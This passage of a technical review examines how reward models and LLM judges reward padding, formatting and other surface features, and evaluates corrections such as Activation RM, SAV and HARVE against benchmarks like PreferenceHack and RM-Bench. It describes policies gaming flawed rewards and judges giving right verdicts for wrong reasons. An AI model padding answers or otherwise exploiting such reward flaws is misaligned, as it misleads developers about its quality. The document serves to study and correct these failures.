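± 1.96 · √(A(1 − A)/N).

With 920 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points either way for scores between 30% and 70%, and smaller near the extremes. With 70 pairs and a score of 80%, it is about 9 points. The professional patterns in RewardHackBench have 62 to 70 test pairs each, so a five-point gap between two models on one pattern is weak evidence of a real difference.

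The formula fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. Six of the eight models correctly ranked all 70 pairs with a reversed burden of proof, and the formula gives a margin of error of zero for that result. The Wilson interval, which Zhou and colleagues use, puts the lower limit at about 95%.

When developers test the same model before and after a correction, the evidence of improvement comes from the pairs whose result changes. Suppose accuracy on 70 pairs rises from 56 correct to 61, a gain of seven points, because eight pairs changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Readers cannot calculate this from the two accuracy percentages alone.

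These margins account only for the choice of test pairs. A different set of 80 examples might have produced a better or worse correction, but PreferenceHack always uses the first 80 of each split. Repeating the adaptation with several random sets would measure this variation. The margins also don't account for how accuracy might differ on pairs from another source. GPT-4o-mini wrote the biased alternatives in both the 80 adaptation examples and the 920 test pairs, so artefacts of its rewriting could also raise the score.

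### What a high score leaves open

In PreferenceHack's text pairs on length, the shorter answer is the better one by design. The rule "choose the shorter answer" would score close to 100% on these pairs, so a model that had only replaced a bias toward long answers with a bias toward short ones would look corrected.

A small model shows why the test can't tell the difference. Suppose that an answer is either right or wrong and either short or long, and that

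r = correct + b·long,

where "correct" and "long" are each one or zero. The four possible scores are then 1 for short and right, 1 + b for long and right, 0 for short and wrong, and b for long and wrong. The short right answer beats the long wrong one whenever b is below 1. The long right answer beats the short wrong one only when b is above −1.

| Bias b | Short right against long wrong | Long right against short wrong |
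|---|---|---|
| 2 (favours length) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 (no bias) | 100% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| −2 (penalises length) | 100% | 0% |

The score in the first column rises from 0% to 100% whether a correction moves b from 2 to 0 or from 2 to −2. Only the score in the second column differs between the two corrections. A crossed test set includes both columns, so that right and wrong answers each occur with and without the feature.

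With b at −2, a policy trained on this reward would learn to cut its answers short instead of padding them, even where the question needs a longer answer. A short wrong answer scores one point more than a long right one, and at the β of 0.1 used earlier, that gap multiplies the odds in favour of the short wrong answer by about 22,000.

Crossed pairs can also miss a length bias. Any b between −1 and 1 passes both columns, because correctness affects the reward more than length does. Yet with b at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the odds of a long right answer over an equally right short one are multiplied by about 148, so the policy will still become wordy. Pairs with subtle errors, where Δq is small, narrow the range of b that passes.

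Pairs with the same content show more, because the difference in their scores is b itself. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used such pairs to compare Markdown formatting with plain prose. On a subsample of 30 pairs, four of five judge models preferred the Markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. With only 30 pairs, the human figure could be off by more than 15 points, but it is still lower than most of the judges' figures.

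For scalar reward models, results on same-content pairs should include the average score gap as well as a percentage. A model with b = 0.01 would choose the long version every time, as would a model with b = 2, but the first model's preference would hardly affect training.

### Crossing style with correctness

RM-Bench, the 2024 test set that supplied the Schrödinger's cat example, already contains the crossed pairs. Liu and colleagues took a right and a wrong answer to each prompt and wrote each in three versions, which were concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, including the wrong ones for chat, maths and code, whereas test sets usually pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's. Human annotators checked the chat answers, and the researchers checked code with unit tests and maths against known solutions.

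Three right versions and three wrong versions give nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues sort them into three groups. In the "easy" group, the right answer has the more elaborate style. In the "normal" group, both answers have the same style, and in the "hard" group the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. These are some of their results:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
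|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | +42.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% | +53.7 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |

The normal column gives a baseline for the other two. The Skywork model misranks a quarter of the pairs even when the styles match, so a perfect correction of its style bias would raise the hard score only to about 75%. If a correction raised it to 90%, something besides removing the bias would have to explain the extra gain.

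SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct shows the reversed pattern in practice. It does worse when the right answer is the more elaborate one, so it leans slightly toward plain answers. Its hard score is the highest of the three by more than 20 points, so a test that used only hard pairs would make it look like the model that best ignores style. The last column shows that it still has a style bias, though a weaker one than the Skywork model's.

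*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses the same subtraction to measure length bias in judges that take images as input. The measure is accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer minus accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. Its size gives the strength of the bias and its sign gives the direction. In the small model above, b = 2 gives +100 points, b = 0 gives zero, and b = −2 gives −100.

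The same work shows how much an overall score depends on the mix of pairs. Its judges also favoured the more informative answer, even when it contradicted the image. In the original dataset, this preference pointed to the wrong answer in only 32% of pairs, and the judges scored above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to just above chance. A single average over an unbalanced test set may therefore mostly measure how often the bias happened to favour the right answer.

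In RM-Bench, GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, which in chat cut the average answer from about 350 or 400 tokens (word fragments) to 40. A summary can leave out the error that made an answer wrong, so some short "wrong" answers may be right. This would lower the easy score for reasons unrelated to style.

Other researchers have built tests of a single feature in both directions. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs correct long reasoning with incorrect short reasoning, and correct short reasoning with incorrect long reasoning. But one-sided tests remain common. *BiasReducer*, a correction method published in September 2026, uses only the hard comparisons from RM-Bench. It also uses the pairs from JudgeBiasBench for length, tone and other surface features, in which the worse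 answer always has the feature. HARVE's RM-Bench results also cover only the hard comparisons.

### What the one-sided test does establish

The simple pairwise test is worth keeping because it checks whether a known exploit still works. Programmers keep a test for a bug after fixing it for the same reason. If a policy has been gaining reward with long wrong answers, the developer first needs to know whether the reward model still scores a long wrong answer above a short right one. If the labels are sound, a low score shows that it does, and good results on other tests cannot make up for that.

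A developer may also have practical reasons to tolerate some overcorrection. If the policy's answers are already far too long, a mild penalty for length may improve them for a while. When the reward favours detail, policies drift towards padding more readily than towards terseness, so a developer might consider a slightly negative b the safer error.

This defence works if the penalty is mild, but the test cannot distinguish a mild penalty from a severe one, because accuracy is 100% for both b = −0.1 and b = −2. After adaptation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranks most of the pairs in PreferenceHack's length split correctly, but without pairs in which the longer summary is better, we cannot tell how much of its gain came from a new preference for brevity.

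A low score is strong evidence that the bias is still there, but a high score is evidence only that one exploit, in the form tested, no longer earns a higher reward. Even a crossed test set can miss answers that a policy reaches in training.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Generative reward models can generate reasons for their verdicts, so those reasons can be checked too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons with those human experts had given for the same pairs.

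In one example, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, saying that playing in advance relieves stress, and sets a limit of 100. The experts preferred the second of two answers. They noted that the first never names the product, uses hashtags and breaks the limit, and that the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second answer. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini gave none of them, and instead praised the second answer for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters. It never checked the ads' length, so it would probably have accepted the same heading above ads that broke the limit.

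To measure this across many pairs, the researchers had GPT-5 break each expert's explanation into separate points and kept pairs with three to seven points. Each tested model listed a fixed number of reasons, for example five, and another language model matched them one to one with the expert's points. Rationale consistency is the average share of the expert's points that a model recovers:

RC = average over pairs of (total match score / number of expert points).

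The matching seems reliable, since two different matching models gave nearly identical results. Among the 19 models evaluated, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

That figure is less bad than it sounds, because a list of five reasons can match at most 71% of an expert's points if the expert made seven, and a good reason that the expert didn't mention gets no credit. A deeper problem is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. A judge could learn to write "the first answer breaks the limit" and still choose based on emoji. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model behaving well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, and nothing in o3-mini's answer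 suggests it is doing that.

Still, the complaint applies to few-shot adaptation, where each example has a label but usually no explanation. A model that has learned to reward concision without loss of content and one that has learned only to reward shorter text can both correctly prefer the first summary in a pair. Scalar reward models output a score without an explanation, so crossed pairs are the main way to tell which of the two a developer has produced.

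### What to report after an adaptation

A developer who claims to have corrected a bias should test the same adapted model on four things:

- The target bias, on new pairs in which the worse answer has the feature. The report should give the number of pairs, the treatment of ties and the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, with the same prompt format before and after.
- The reverse and neutral cases. These are pairs in which the better answer has the feature, pairs in which both answers have it or lack it, and pairs with the same content, for which the report should include the average gap in score.
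- Biases that nobody tried to correct. A model adapted against length may have become more fond of lists or confident claims, and each of these needs its own result, since an average can hide a pattern at 21%.
- General ability, on a broad test such as RewardBench. A model that has lost some of its ability to recognise correct code is a poor trade for shorter answers.

All four results must come from the same model, a requirement that is easy to miss. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* reports results on both PreferenceHack and RewardBench, but it adapts the model separately for each, using examples from that benchmark. We therefore can't tell from the RewardBench results whether the model adapted to correct length bias got worse at anything else.

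For scalar reward models, most of the extra testing takes little compute. Scoring each of the six RM-Bench answers to a prompt once gives all nine comparisons, and computing the hard score for a full set of prompts already requires scoring four of the six answers to each prompt.

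## Adapting a model with examples in its prompt or activations

The easiest way to correct a generative reward model is to give it labelled pairs before it judges, either in its prompt or through its internal activations. Neither method changes the model's weights, so a developer can try a correction and remove it without retraining the model.

### Learning a taste and overriding a bias

Few-shot preference learning means predicting which of two new answers a person would prefer, given a few pairs they have already labelled. Much of the research is about personalisation, because people want different things from a language model and a reward model trained on their pooled choices averages out the differences.

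Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, train a language model to infer a user's taste from examples. In each training step they pick a user, put some of that user's labelled pairs in the prompt, and train the model to predict the user's choice on a different pair:

minimise over θ: E_users [ loss_θ(new pair | N labelled pairs from the same user) ].

After training on many users, the model can adapt to a new user from examples without further training. Researchers call this meta-learning because the model learns how to learn from examples. N choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, so eight examples could in principle separate 256. The training data consisted of over a million preferences from simulated users. In a study with real people, participants preferred the personalised answers to those of an unpersonalised model 70% of the time.

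*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model a description of the user as an extra input. A separate network produces this description by turning each labelled pair into a vector and averaging the vectors. The first test used a simulated population with two kinds of user who disagree on half of all pairs, where a model that knows nothing about the user can reach at most 75% accuracy. The paper's model scored 75.2% with no examples, 80.0% with one, 88.2% with three and 97.2% with ten.

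A pair of answers doesn't help to distinguish two kinds of user if both would choose the same answer. When Kobalczyk and colleagues moved on to real chatbot answers, with one simulated user who cares about helpfulness and another who cares about honesty, they kept only the pairs on which the two users disagree.

Correcting a bias and adapting to a user's preferences are different goals, but the labelled examples can be identical. If a developer labels eight pairs in which a short summary is better than a padded one, a user who simply likes brevity would give the same labels. In one test by Singh and colleagues, simulated users differ in whether they like concise or verbose reviews, and positive or negative ones, whereas PreferenceHack, the benchmark described earlier, treats verbosity and positivity as biases.

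The developer wants the bonus for length, b, to be zero, while the user who likes brevity wants it to be negative. A model that learns to prefer shorter answers is therefore correct for the user but overcorrected for the developer. The eight pairs fit both aims, so the developer would have to add ties or pairs in which the longer answer is better.

In FSPO, the model can first write a description of the user based on the examples, and then use that description when it answers. The same step might help a developer check whether a judge had inferred "prefers short answers" or "dislikes padding", although the stated reason may not be what drives the verdicts.

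### Why a bias is harder to override

Personalisation also has an easier starting point than bias correction. Singh and colleagues train on users from both ends of each scale, so without examples their model should not strongly favour either taste. A reward model with a length bias starts with a strong preference that the examples have to overcome.

A Bayesian calculation shows how much a model's existing tendency can matter. Suppose each labelled example is three times as likely if padding is worthless as if longer answers are better. If the odds start even, four examples make them 81 to 1 that padding is worthless. If they start at 10,000 to 1 in favour of longer answers, the same four examples reduce them only to about 123 to 1, and it takes nine examples to make it more likely that padding is worthless. Language models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the examples in a prompt do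 have to outweigh the model's existing tendency.

The model can also fit the labels while keeping its bias. If the short summary in an example is also more accurate, accuracy explains the label, and the example provides little evidence about length.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a related difficulty, which arises when a new person's preferences are unlike those in the training data. They describe each answer by a known list of features and each person by an unknown list of weights θ, so that the reward is the inner product of the two. A transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) sees N labelled pairs and predicts the person's choice on a new one. In the simplified, one-layer version that they analyse, the prediction is

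P(y₁ beats y₀) = σ( (1/N) · Σ zᵢ · dᵢᵀ U d ),

where dᵢ is the difference between the features of the two answers in example i, zᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the person chose, and d is the difference for the new pair. The matrix U comes from training and stays fixed afterwards. In effect, the model averages the labelled differences and uses U to convert this average into an estimate of the person's weights.

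Sun and colleagues prove that for some people this estimate stays wrong however many examples the model sees, because the labels saturate. If two answers differ in reward by Δr, the average label is tanh(Δr/2), which is 0.46 for a gap of one point, 0.76 for two and 0.96 for four. A four-point preference therefore produces an average label only about twice as large as a one-point preference does. A fixed matrix can be tuned to the preferences typical of the training data, but it can't undo this distortion for every possible person.

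They propose recording how long people take to choose, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, the average label divided by the average response time equals 2Δr, so this ratio grows in proportion to the strength of the preference. They tested the idea on simulated people with both the one-layer model and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019:

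| Input | Model | People like those in training | People unlike those in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | One-layer | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Labels only | GPT-2 | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Labels and response times | One-layer | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Labels and response times | GPT-2 | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Another experiment used data from 42 real people choosing between pairs of snacks. With 16 examples from a new group of people, accuracy was 63.1% from labels alone and 70.5% with response times.

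Sun and colleagues' proof does not establish their conclusion that adapting to unseen people from binary labels alone is "fundamentally impossible", even with expressive transformers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often people choose an answer shows how strongly they prefer it, and ordinary logistic regression can recover the weights from enough binary labels. The obstacle in the proof is the fixed matrix. GPT-2's drop from 92.5% to 69.4% suggests that a more flexible model also has trouble, but this is one small model trained on simulated data.

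The experiments concern differences in people's tastes, so they are only indirect evidence about biases. They do suggest that a model interprets examples based on the preferences it was trained on, few of which would have involved ignoring length. Response times would rarely help a developer, because pairs written by GPT-4o-mini and labelled by construction don't have them.

### Examples in the judge's prompt

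The simplest way to adapt an LLM judge is to paste labelled pairs into its prompt. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* tried this on PreferenceHack with eight examples and two open models. Both models wrote an explanation and then a verdict, whether or not the prompt included the examples.

| Text split | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no examples | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, eight examples | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, no examples | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, eight examples |
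|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.41% | 8.70% | 14.46% | 23.15% |
| Format | 41.63% | 47.39% | 44.89% | 37.50% |
| Positivity | 88.70% | 87.28% | 59.24% | 57.17% |

The examples helped on length, but both models still did far worse than random guessing. They helped one model on format and hurt the other. Taking a majority vote over three sampled verdicts didn't help. Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 1.41% on length, as expected if its errors come from a consistent preference rather than random variation between samples.

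This was a weak test of prompting, though. The instructions already told the judge to ignore length, style and tone, so the examples mostly repeated advice that had failed. The examples showed only a verdict, although the instructions also asked for an explanation. They also put the verdict in double square brackets when the prompt asked for single ones, which may have lowered accuracy, depending on how the researchers extracted the verdicts. A carefully written prompt that explains what padding looks like might do much better.

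### Steering attention heads

The paper's own method, Activation RM, uses the examples to change the model's internal activations while it judges. A transformer processes text in layers, each containing multiple attention heads. For each token, a head gathers information from earlier tokens and outputs a vector. The vectors at the last token of the prompt help determine the first word of the model's reply.

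The method has five steps:

1. The developer writes each labelled example as a question to the model, about either a pair of answers or a single one.
2. The model reads each question, and the developer records the output of every attention head at the last token. Averaging over the n examples gives one vector per head, μ_h = (1/n) · Σ z_h,i, where z_h,i is the output of head h on example i.
3. A search picks the heads to modify. It uses REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and gives each head a probability of being chosen. It samples a set of heads, inserts their averages, and compares the resulting verdicts with the correct labels. Heads in sets that do well become more probable. The search runs for 600 steps.
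4. When the model judges something new, the stored averages replace the outputs of the chosen heads.
5. The developer reads off the probability of "Yes" for a single answer, or compares those of "A" and "B" for a pair, which is the format in the code for PreferenceHack.

The inserted averages are the same for every pair, so they contain no information about the two answers being compared. If they replaced every head's output at the last token, the model would give the same verdict for every pair. The method therefore has to leave some heads unchanged to carry information about the answers, and the inserted averages can only change how the model uses that information.

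Since the better answer is randomly A or B, averaging should cancel out any tendency to say one letter and keep what the examples have in common. The examples in the length split all favor the answer without padding, but they also all favor the shorter answer, and the search in step 3 rewards heads that encode either preference.

The researchers tentatively suggest that steering might work better than a prompt because a model's internal states may reflect a more accurate understanding than its final output. Steering could strengthen the states associated with the right judgement.

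### Reading the heads without changing them

Sparse attention vectors (SAV), a 2024 method by some of the same researchers, uses the same recordings, but as input to a classifier. SAV averages each head's output separately for the examples labelled A and those labelled B, then keeps the heads whose outputs best separate the two groups. For a new pair, each of these heads votes for the label whose average is closer to its output, and the majority wins. The model doesn't have to generate a verdict, because the classifier gets it from the heads' outputs.

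SAV is the fairest comparison for Activation RM, because both can use all 80 labelled pairs in each PreferenceHack split, while the prompted judge used eight. Both methods also learn from labelled examples which heads matter, so any advantage Activation RM has over SAV has to come from inserting the vectors and running the rest of the model's computation.

*JudgeBreak* (2026) provides separate evidence that a model's hidden states can contain more information about quality than its verdicts do. The benchmark covers 95 settings, including creative writing, summarisation and safety. Linear probes (simple classifiers) trained on Qwen3-32B's hidden states averaged 78.1% pairwise accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or unadapted GPT-5.4 judge. Automatically optimising GPT-5.4's prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks, which is another reason not to judge prompting by the eight-example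 result.

The largest gap between probes and reward models in *JudgeBreak* was on creative writing annotated by experts, where the probes scored 96% and the reward models only 11% to 15%. Scores so far below chance suggest that these reward models, like Qwen2.5-VL-7B on length, could detect the relevant differences but mostly favoured the wrong response. Labelled examples can easily correct this kind of error.

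### Results on PreferenceHack

The tables show accuracy on the test pairs. The "no examples" column gives the token-probability figures, which are the baseline for Activation RM. The eight-example judge gave written verdicts, so the figures to compare it with are in the previous table.

Results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Split | No examples | Eight examples in prompt | SAV | Activation RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
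| Length | 17.72% | 8.70% | 73.50% | 78.37% |
| Format | 50.65% | 47.39% | 65.75% | 68.26% |
| Positivity | 93.59% | 87.28% | 93.80% | 96.74% |
| Image and length | 35.20% | 25.40% | 78.65% | 84.25% |
| Image and format | 58.40% | 53.85% | 70.35% | 75.50% |
| Image and positivity | 88.25% | 80.60% | 88.90% | 91.80% |

Results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B:

| Split | No examples | Eight examples in prompt | SAV | Activation RM |
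|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 45.54% | 23.15% | 45.80% | 49.24% |
| Format | 47.17% | 37.50% | 75.30% | 79.89% |
| Positivity | 76.96% | 57.17% | 86.45% | 90.11% |
| Image and length | 57.80% | 38.45% | 60.25% | 65.70% |
| Image and format | 54.25% | 45.65% | 78.40% | 83.45% |
| Image and positivity | 71.40% | 52.30% | 80.65% | 85.25% |

On length, steering raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by about 60 points over the token-probability baseline, and the labels clearly changed its verdicts. But SAV achieves most of that improvement without steering, reaching 73.50%. Activation RM beats SAV in all twelve rows, by 2.5 to 5.6 points, so inserting the vectors seems to help, though much less than the comparison with the prompted judge suggests.

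Even this lead is a little uncertain. All the text scores except SAV's correspond to a whole number of pairs out of 920, but most of SAV's text scores and most of the image scores don't. For example, 73.50% of 920 is 676.2 pairs. The researchers may have rounded some scores or averaged several runs, but they don't explain the difference.

The correction for length failed on LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Its score of 49.24% is what a judge would get by always choosing A. The 3.7-point gain over the token-probability baseline is small enough to be due to chance.

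The same model gained 33 points on format, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 61 points on length and only 18 on format. The paper doesn't explain why length was easy to correct in one model and format in the other. A developer with a different model would have to test each bias separately.

The paper also points out that Activation RM outperforms GPT-4o, which it does on all six splits with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But GPT-4o judged without any examples, so the comparison shows that a small adapted model can beat a larger unadapted one on a known bias, not how GPT-4o would do with the same 80 pairs.

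### How many examples it takes

The researchers present their method as a way to adapt "quickly" to newly discovered biases, and they tested how accuracy depends on the number of examples. They ran this test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RewardBench, the general test of reward models, and not on PreferenceHack:

| Examples per category | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 12 | 76.06% |
| 20 | 76.67% |
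| 40 | 75.98% |
| 80 | 76.88% |
| 130 | 77.24% |

Performance hardly changed with the number of examples, and 40 examples did slightly worse than 12, although the paper says that performance scales with the number of examples. This could be good news, since a dozen examples seem to be nearly enough.

However, RewardBench mostly tests something the model can already do. With no examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's written verdicts were 71.97% correct, but its token probabilities were only 50.06% correct. The model could therefore often tell which answer was better but didn't express this in a single token. A dozen examples may have been enough to fix that. Overriding a preference that is wrong on 98.6% of pairs could take far more, for the reason shown by the Bayesian calculation, and the researchers report no results on the biases with fewer than 80 examples available.

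A second experiment on RewardBench varied the number of "shots" used for each entry when computing the averages. According to the text, more shots tended to help LLaVA-OneVision-7B, but its reported accuracy was 68.84% with two shots, 64.91% with four and 64.95% with eight. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's row for eight shots matches LLaVA-OneVision-7B's row for four in every column, presumably because of a copying error.

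The method also involves some training, despite the claim that it needs none. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the search fits a selection probability for every head to labelled data over 600 steps. With several hundred heads and at most 80 labelled pairs, the search could overfit to those pairs. The high scores on 920 new pairs show that overfitting was not a serious problem for most splits, at least when the new pairs come from the same source.

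Even so, the method isn't slow. GPT-4o-mini can write 80 biased alternatives cheaply, the experiments ran on a single graphics processor, and the adapted model needs no examples in its prompt when judging. On RewardBench, the method did somewhat better than lightweight fine-tuning (LoRA) on 130 examples. Needing 80 pairs is still much better than needing thousands, but it is unknown whether ten or twenty would be enough for a newly discovered bias.

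### Which criteria suit a few examples

The researchers argue that few-shot methods work best when the criterion is well specified. A handful of examples can define the difference between safe and unsafe answers, they say, but can't cover all of maths, from geometry to number theory. On this view, correcting a known bias is close to an ideal use of few-shot methods.

Their results support this only in part. On a version of RewardBench with images, steering raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy on safety from 4.90% to 81.62% and slightly lowered it in all six other categories. But 4.90% is again far below chance, so the examples may have done little more than reverse the model's verdicts. On the text version, reasoning improved more than safety. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained about two points on safety and eight on reasoning, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained two and sixteen.

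Bias corrections can also be hard to specify with a few examples. A few examples convey "prefer the shorter answer" well, but the developer wants something closer to "ignore length unless the extra words are useful", which is much harder to define with examples that all favour the shorter answer. If the researchers are right that few-shot methods favour simple criteria, such a method will tend to learn the simpler rule whenever both rules fit the labels.

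### Limits and missing tests

The researchers note that Activation RM needs access to a model's internal activations, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-4o or Claude, although the companies that run those models could. They say it may work less well for broad criteria such as mathematical correctness. They tested it only on single exchanges and don't know how steering would behave over a long conversation.

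A larger gap is the lack of evidence about how Activation RM affects a policy. Singh and colleagues evaluated the answers that their personalised model writes, including with real users. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* says that Activation RM scores could rank samples in best-of-n or serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, but reports no experiment with either. Its July 2026 version adds the claim that the method copes with noisy examples and spurious reward signals. That would be useful when a language model writes the pairs and gets some wrong, but the claim is about the judge, not the answers that a policy would learn to write.

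## Removing a bias direction from a scalar reward model

A scalar reward model can't learn from examples in a prompt, but its score is linear in its last hidden state (r = w·h), so a developer can correct a bias with arithmetic. The developer uses a few labelled pairs to find the direction in which h moves when an answer gains the feature the model wrongly favours, then changes the model so that moving in that direction no longer affects the score.

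### Two ways to describe the same edit

Let v be the bias direction, scaled to length one. The part of a hidden state that lies along it is (v·h)v, and the developer can subtract some or all of this part before the reward head reads the hidden state:

h_new = h − α(v·h)v.

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and α = 1 removes the whole component. The new score is

w·h_new = w·h − α(v·h)(w·v) = (w − α(w·v)v)·h.

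The last expression is the score of the original hidden state under a different reward head, w_new = w − α(w·v)v. Editing the head once therefore gives the same scores as editing every hidden state, and it is more convenient because it adds no computation when the model scores an answer. With several bias directions, the formula becomes w_new = w − αPw, where P projects onto the span of those directions.

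If adding the feature moves the hidden state by δ, exactly along v, the edited model changes the score by

w_new·δ = (1 − α)(w·δ).

Setting α to 0.5 halves the bonus for the feature, 1 removes it, and 2 turns it into a penalty of the same size.

### HARVE step by step

HARVE, which Liu and colleagues published together with RewardHackBench, edits the reward head in five steps:

1. Score the training pairs for each of the eight professional patterns, about 20 per pattern, and target the three or four patterns on which the reward model does worst.
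2. For each target pattern, keep only the pairs that fool the model, meaning that it scores the faulty ("hacked") answer above the correct ("gold") one.
3. Subtract the gold answer's hidden state from the hacked answer's, average these differences over the fooled pairs, and scale the result to length one. This gives one direction per pattern.
4. Replace the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space, and build P from them. The original directions overlap, so subtracting them one after another would remove some of what they share more than once.
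5. Set w_new = w − αPw.

The second step matters because a reward model usually ranks many of the pairs correctly. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between the reward head and each direction, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposed. With all the training pairs, the average cosine was −0.05. A negative value means the model already gives the hacked answers lower scores overall, so removing that direction would delete a correct preference.

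With only the fooled pairs, the average cosine rose to +0.24. The filter guarantees a positive cosine because it keeps only pairs in which the difference raises the score. Liu and colleagues nevertheless take the rise as evidence that fooled pairs isolate what the model wrongly rewards. The filter also leaves very little data, since each direction comes from 3 to 20 fooled pairs, about nine on average.

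### Why the edit needs a strength above 1

For example, suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, the first measuring sound reasoning and the second measuring impressive citations. The reward head is w = (1, 0.5), the gold answer's hidden state is (2, 1) and the hacked answer's is (1, 4). Subtracting the gold state from the hacked one gives (−1, 3), and projecting w onto this difference gives Pw = (−0.05, 0.15).

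| α | Edited reward head | Gold score | Hacked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (1, 0.5) | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | (1.05, 0.35) | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 1.25 | (1.0625, 0.3125) | 2.44 | 2.31 |

At α = 1 the two answers tie, and pairwise accuracy counts a tie as a failure. The edit has removed the whole difference between the two answers from the score, including the gold answer's better reasoning. If the developer could remove the second coordinate alone, the head would be (1, 0), and the gold answer would score 2 and the hacked answer 1. But a hacked-minus-gold difference contains both the misleading feature and the loss of quality, so HARVE can't separate them.

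The same thing happens with many pairs. At α = 1, the average score gap over the fooled pairs for each target pattern is exactly zero, so some pairs are ranked correctly and others are not. A higher α shifts the average in favour of the gold answers. Consistent with this, the α chosen for each of the eight reward models was above 1, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50.

The drawback is that movement along these directions now lowers the score. By the formula above, an α of 1.25 reverses the original preference at a quarter of its strength, and an α of 2.5, the value for RM-Mistral-7B, reverses it at one and a half times its strength. Reversing the preference is desirable if the direction represents bad reasoning, but a mistake if it represents a surface feature that good answers can also have. For example, one target pattern is an answer stripped of its proper caveats. Reversing the model's preference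 for that pattern means rewarding caveats, and the model may then do so even where they aren't needed.

### What HARVE achieved

The table shows accuracy on the target patterns before and after the edit, then the percentage-point change in accuracy on the other patterns and on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | α | Target patterns | Other patterns | RM-Bench, hard |
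|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.25 | 53.2% → 85.5% | +4.4 | +5.1 |
| InternLM2-reward (1.8B) | 1.10 | 58.9% → 78.9% | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 46.5% → 82.9% | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 75.1% → 92.4% | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 2.50 | 67.9% → 90.3% | +4.2 | +20.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (8B) | 1.75 | 57.5% → 87.0% | +0.9 | +3.9 |
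| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 1.10 | 65.9% → 84.4% | −1.6 | +6.5 |
| InternLM2-reward (20B) | 1.60 | 73.2% → 88.4% | −1.9 | +1.1 |

These improvements are large for so few examples, and they exceed those of the fine-tuning baselines that Liu and colleagues tried. The average gain is 24.0 points on the target patterns and 5.3 on RM-Bench, although Liu and colleagues give lower figures in the text, 21.1 and 2.4. They also write that all eight models improved on the non-target patterns, but their results table shows small declines for three. Overall, the results still show a large gain on the targets and little change elsewhere.

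RM-Mistral accounts for much of the average gain on RM-Bench, which is 3.1 points without it. Some models also lost accuracy in individual categories. GRM-Llama-3.2 rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat questions but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on maths, and Skywork-V2-Qwen3 lost seven points on code.

The RM-Bench results aren't a fully independent test, because they influenced the choice of α. The paper says in one place that the researchers chose α using only a development set of 79 pairs, but elsewhere that they weighed accuracy on the target patterns against RM-Bench results. More seriously, both benchmarks are one-sided as used here, so they wouldn't expose a reversed preference. A model that now penalises citations or polished writing would count as improved.

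The main results also give only one average for the three "sycophantic" patterns, which include both missing caveats and disclaimers instead of an answer. GRM-Llama-3.2 had done badly on missing caveats and very well on disclaimers. Its average rose from 64.8% to 89.5%, but we can't tell from that whether fixing one pattern made the other worse.

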